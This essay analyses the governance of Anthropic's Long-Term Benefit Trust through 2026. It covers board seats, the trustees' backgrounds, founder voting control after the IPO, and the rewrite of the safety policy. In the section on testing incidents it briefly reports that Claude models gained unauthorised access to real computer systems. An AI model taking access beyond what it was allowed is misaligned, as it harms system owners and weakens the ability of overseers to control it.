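In November 2023, a co-founder and more than 700 employees defeated OpenAI's directors by threatening to leave. If Mowshowitz is right, the equivalent people at Anthropic could defeat the trustees with a vote, which would be more orderly and would not require anyone to threaten the company's survival. But the Trust would then be weakest against management when management is popular with its staff, as OpenAI's board was.

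### Financial interests of trustees and directors

The rule against financial interests in Anthropic applies to the trustees, who, according to Anthropic, hold no equity, do not share in the profits and are paid only for their time and service. Neither Anthropic's description of the Trust nor the lawyers' account extends that rule to the directors whom the trustees elect, although people often describe the board as having a disinterested majority.

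Anthropic did not mention pay or shares when it announced its two most recent directors. Companies often pay directors partly in stock, which Anthropic gave as one reason directors usually favour stockholders. If a Trust-elected director had held 50,000 shares, they would have been worth $4.15 million at the price in Anthropic's November 2026 listing and about $5.6 million when trading opened the next day. A decision to withhold a major model could quickly erase that gain.

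A director with a large shareholding could still count as independent under stock exchange rules. The Trust could remove a director who seemed too worried about the share price, but only if it noticed the problem. A simpler protection would be to pay Trust-elected directors only in cash and have them hold no stock.

The largest known holdings belong to the two founders on the board. Financial Express' *Anthropic IPO* reports that Dario Amodei holds about 245 million shares and his sister Daniela Amodei, the company's president, about 241 million, including certain options. Each stake was worth roughly $20 billion at the offer price. The founders have promised to give 80 percent of their wealth to charity, which would leave each with about $4 billion.

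### The seven seats

loops counted the seats in early October 2026, before the listing:

| Director | Background | Elected by |
|---|---|---|
| Dario Amodei | Co-founder and chief executive | Common stockholders |
| Daniela Amodei | Co-founder and president, and chair of the board | Common stockholders |
| Yasmin Razavi | Holds the seat created for investors | Preferred stockholders |
| Reed Hastings | Co-founder of Netflix | The Trust |
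| Chris Liddell | Former finance chief of Microsoft and General Motors | The Trust |
| Vas Narasimhan | Physician and chief executive of the drug maker Novartis | The Trust |
| Vacant | Jay Kreps held the seat until May 2026 | The Trust |

Kreps served for about two years, and Hastings joined after him. Liddell, a deputy chief of staff in Donald Trump's first White House, joined on February 13, 2026 (Anthropic, 2026). The company did not say who had elected him, but loops concluded by elimination that the Trust must have. Narasimhan followed that spring, and Anthropic said his appointment gave Trust-appointed directors a majority.

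The Trust-elected majority was short-lived because Kreps resigned in May, leaving three directors elected by the Trust and three elected by stockholders. Under the charter examined in *Loops*, the chief executive breaks ties unless he has a conflict of interest. If the two groups had split evenly over a product release, Dario Amodei would have made the decision. The trustees could have ended the even split by filling one seat, but had not done so by October.

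#### Experience of AI safety

Only one of the Trust's five original trustees still serves: Neil Buddy Shah, head of the Clinton Health Access Initiative, who chairs the Trust. The other four were Christiano; Jason Matheny, head of the RAND Corporation; Kanika Bahl, head of the development charity Evidence Action; and Zach Robinson of Effective Ventures US.

Anthropic later announced that Richard Fontaine, who runs a national security think tank, had joined the trust. Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar, a former California Supreme Court justice, joined in January 2026, when Bahl and Robinson left (Anthropic, 2026). Ben Bernanke, the former chair of the Federal Reserve, joined in July. Kahn (2026) reports in *Anthropic adds Harvard astrophysicist Chris Stubbs to the trust* that Stubbs's appointment in October brought the number of trustees to four, with one seat still empty.

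Anthropic's prospectus, *Form S-1* (2026), lists AI safety first among the trustees' intended fields of expertise. Judging by the biographies the company has published, none of the four trustees has made a career in AI safety, and neither has any of the three directors the Trust had elected by October. Cuéllar probably came closest among recent trustees, since he co-led a California working group on advanced AI models. He left the Trust in August to become Anthropic's chief global affairs officer.

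Mowshowitz calls the Trust "a good governance body, not an AI safety body". That seems fair, but it may undersell some of the members. Narasimhan has overseen the approval of more than 35 medicines, so he knows what it is like to wait for evidence before selling a valuable product. He and Liddell make up the board's safety and risk committee, according to The Standard's *Who controls powerful AI?*. They may ask good questions about a release, but will find it hard to judge a technical answer without help from people outside management.

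The director with the most experience of AI safety is probably Dario Amodei, whom the others are supposed to supervise. The board benefits from his expertise when he is right about a danger, but few of the directors could tell if he were wrong about it or under pressure to understate it.

Cuéllar's move to management raises a different problem. A trustee who hopes for a senior job at a company worth more than $1 trillion has a financial interest in pleasing its managers, even without owning shares. Nobody has suggested that Cuéllar did anything improper as a trustee. A waiting period between serving as a trustee and joining management would help, but the published descriptions of the Trust do not mention one.

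### What the prospectus changed

Anthropic published its prospectus on October 26, 2026, and its shares began trading on the Nasdaq exchange on November 19. The company's own summary is that the Trust "generally has the authority" to elect and remove directors who make up a majority of the board. HeadTopics' *Anthropic IPO Filings Detail Governance Structure and Public Benefit Trust*, a rewritten news report, explains why "generally" matters:

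- The Trust alone elects three directors.
- Stockholders elect three more, and the founders have a majority of those votes.
- The Trust nominates the seventh, but can neither appoint nor remove that person without the consent of the board's nominating committee.

The Trust can freely fill only three of the seven board seats. HeadTopics predicts that the founders will control the nominating committee. Mowshowitz notes that one of the Trust's seats is more complicated than the others.

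Lawyers use a similar method to pick arbitrators, where each side names one and the two sides agree on the third. The method makes sense for preventing either the founders or the trustees from suddenly taking control, but it is less suitable for letting the trustees overrule the founders on safety, because both must accept the person with the deciding vote.

If the trustees want a new chief executive, they can replace their three directors with people who agree. Those three need a fourth vote if everyone attends, and the obvious candidate is the seventh director. If that director refuses, the trustees cannot replace him or her without the committee's consent. In 2023 an Anthropic spokesperson told TheWrap that the Trust could not remove the chief executive or any other employee (*After OpenAI’s Chaos, Anthropic Has An Opportunity*). That was true of the Trust's direct powers, and the new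 rule also makes it harder for the Trust to remove the chief executive indirectly, through the board.

Anthropic has used the exemption for controlled companies to put Daniela Amodei, a founder, on its nominating committee, which can veto one of the Trust's choices. According to The Standard, Anthropic qualifies for the exemption because of the Trust's power over the board.

The founders decide by majority how to vote their Class F share, with one vote for each founder still at the company. The Straits Times' *Anthropic leaders to control AI lab via ‘Founder LLC’* reports that this would spread power more widely than at SpaceX, where Elon Musk dominates. Four founders can currently decide how 50.1 percent of the votes are cast. They can elect three directors but have no direct say over the Trust's three.

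The founders' control helps the mission in some ways. Ordinary investors cannot vote in directors who promise faster releases, and Google and Amazon hold shares without general voting rights. A stockholder revolt after a costly pause would fail as long as most of the founders supported the pause. Although the structure protects cautious managers very well, it gives the trustees much less power over management that is not cautious.

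### The 2026 rewrite of the safety policy

Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy sets out the safeguards the company needs as its models become more dangerous. A new version, effective February 24, 2026, dropped an earlier pledge to pause development if those safeguards were inadequate. Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (2026) and Transformer's *The end of voluntary pauses* (2026) report that Anthropic would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor.

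Anthropic had created the Trust for decisions like this one. There appears to be no public record of what the trustees advised or how individual directors voted, but some of them had little time to influence the decision. Liddell, one of three Trust-elected directors on the six-member board, had joined 11 days earlier, and Cuéllar, one of only three trustees, had served for about five weeks. Even if all three Trust-elected directors had opposed the change, they could not have outvoted the other three.

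They might have had the votes if the trustees had moved faster. Longterm Wiki's entry suggests that the Trust's phase-in was complete by about November 2024, more than a year before the rewrite. Anthropic can reply that it promised a Trust-elected majority by 2027 and delivered one early. Both points can be true, because the trustees could use their power before the deadline.

The trustees may also have agreed with the change. If a careful developer stops while its rivals continue, less careful companies may soon have the most advanced systems. An honest trustee could have accepted that argument, particularly one required to consider stockholders as well. Anthropic still takes much the same position. According to Mowshowitz, it commits in its prospectus to accepting outside evaluators unilaterally, but treats slower development as something the whole industry would have to adopt.

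The newsletter article *The Trillion-Dollar Pause* discusses five forces that might make Anthropic delay its next training run: its own scaling policy, customers, suppliers of computing power, the public as shareholders, and the Trust. It describes the first four as no longer effective or never effective. Anthropic's rewrite of its scaling policy is a good reason to discount that policy, because a company can change its own rules. The rewrite also makes the Trust more important, as one of the few remaining checks that management cannot change by itself.

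### The pauses after the testing incidents

On July 30, 2026, Anthropic reported three incidents in which its Claude models gained unauthorised access to real computer systems. It planned an independent review with METR, a group that evaluates AI models. In *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026), Anthropic also reported stopping external cybersecurity evaluations and pausing some of its riskier training environments for several weeks.

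Anthropic made these pauses despite their downsides, and after it had given up its general promise to pause. But it announced them simply as company decisions, as OpenAI did with its own pauses that summer, so it is unclear whether the directors or trustees had any part in them.

The Trust was not in a strong position to help, because its directors still held only three of the six occupied seats and Cuéllar's departure in August had reduced the trustees to three. Zico Kolter testified under oath that OpenAI's committee had delayed models, but no comparable evidence about Anthropic's trustees or its safety and risk committee seems to be public. The Standard's account of the prospectus mentions no power for Anthropic's committee to halt a release.

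Anthropic could settle much of this by disclosing when the trustees learned of each incident, what they asked for, and whether management had already decided to pause. This would not require publishing any dangerous technical details.

### The decision to sell shares

Anthropic raised $81.3 billion in its initial public offering, the most any company has raised by going public, according to CBS News' *Anthropic shares jump in Nasdaq trading debut after record IPO* (2026). OpenAI had postponed its own listing because it feared pressure from investors.

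Anthropic dealt with the same danger through its voting structure. NDTV Profit's *Can An AI Trust Fire The CEO?* reports that the company warned investors it might delay or abandon opportunities for the sake of its public benefit purpose, even if this hurt the share price. On the day of the listing, Dario Amodei promised to take "as long as is necessary" to train and release models and not to give in to business or political pressure, according to Hindustan Times' *Anthropic CEO vows not to compromise on AI safety after record IPO*.

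His promise is clear, but it comes from management, as did the pledge that Anthropic dropped in February. The promise would be more credible if the trustees could enforce it.

Anthropic could afford a pause for a while. The Tech Portal's *Anthropic opens at $111.50, breaching $2Tn valuation, but has pared gains since* (2026) reports that the company had $131.8 billion in cash and short-term investments at the end of September. It had committed to about $895 billion of purchases and leases, with $69.8 billion due within a year. Together with its share of the listing proceeds, about $79 billion, its cash and investments were roughly three times the amount due that first year, not counting salaries and other costs.

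The later payments are the greater concern. To meet commitments of that size, Anthropic would have to sell far more than it does now, so a long delay would become harder to bear each year. A board that approves such contracts is making a decision about future safety, even if nobody presents it that way.

The trustees' part in the new share structure is uncertain. The September charter gave the Trust four directors, and the new rule requires a committee's consent for one of them. Under the process Morley and colleagues describe, cutting the Trust's powers requires either the trustees' agreement or a supermajority of stockholders. The trustees' agreement seems much more likely, unless an earlier private contract had already limited the Trust's choice. They may have thought founder control was worth accepting to keep public investors at a distance. They have not explained their reasons, though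 they gave up a good deal of power if they did agree.

### Stability and secrecy

Anthropic defends the Trust mainly by arguing that it avoids sudden crises. After OpenAI's directors dismissed Altman in 2023, worried investors and customers asked Brian Israel, the company's general counsel, whether the same could happen at Anthropic. TIME reports that he told them it could not. The trustees do not run the company, and the directors they elect owe duties to stockholders as well as to the mission. Morley and colleagues add that one-year terms make trustees answer regularly to their peers.

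Gillian Hadfield, a law professor who talked to Anthropic while it was designing the Trust, agreed that stability was important to the founders but told TheWrap that a similar crisis could happen at Anthropic. At the time, the trustees stood to gain an unrestricted majority. The 2026 rules make such a crisis less likely because the trustees now need an ally whom the nominating committee has accepted.

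Critics have complained most persistently about secrecy. *Maybe Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust is powerless* pointed out that outsiders could not see the terms on which stockholders might overrule the trustees. In October 2026 outsiders still could not read the trust agreement, or a separate voting agreement that the Trust seems to have signed. The voting agreement might oblige the Trust to elect certain people, in which case the number of seats it fills would be a poor guide to who really chose the directors.

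Anthropic can partly answer that its prospectus describes its structure in far more detail than it had given before. A company may also have good reason to keep some contracts with investors private, but this applies less clearly to the rules for a body that exists to protect the public. loops expected that the listing might make both agreements public, and recommended publishing them anyway.

Critics also point out that the trustees have never publicly opposed management. This is weak evidence either way. Trustees who can change a decision with a phone call don't need a public fight, and the company would probably rather listen to them than have one. But trustees who never object would look the same from outside. Sarah Kreps, a professor at Cornell, told HeadTopics' original reporters that the real test will come when the public benefit is costly. Stavros Gadinis, a law professor at Berkeley,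 thinks the Trust can hold Anthropic accountable on safety only to a limited extent.

The Trust's power should grow when the founders leave. Once most of them have gone, the Class F share will disappear, and Anthropic will divide its board into three groups with staggered three-year terms. Mowshowitz expects the Trust to run the company from then on, but he expects the founders to keep control until well after the period in which Anthropic predicts the most dramatic advances in AI. The trustees may therefore not gain their strongest powers until after the decisions that most needed their oversight.
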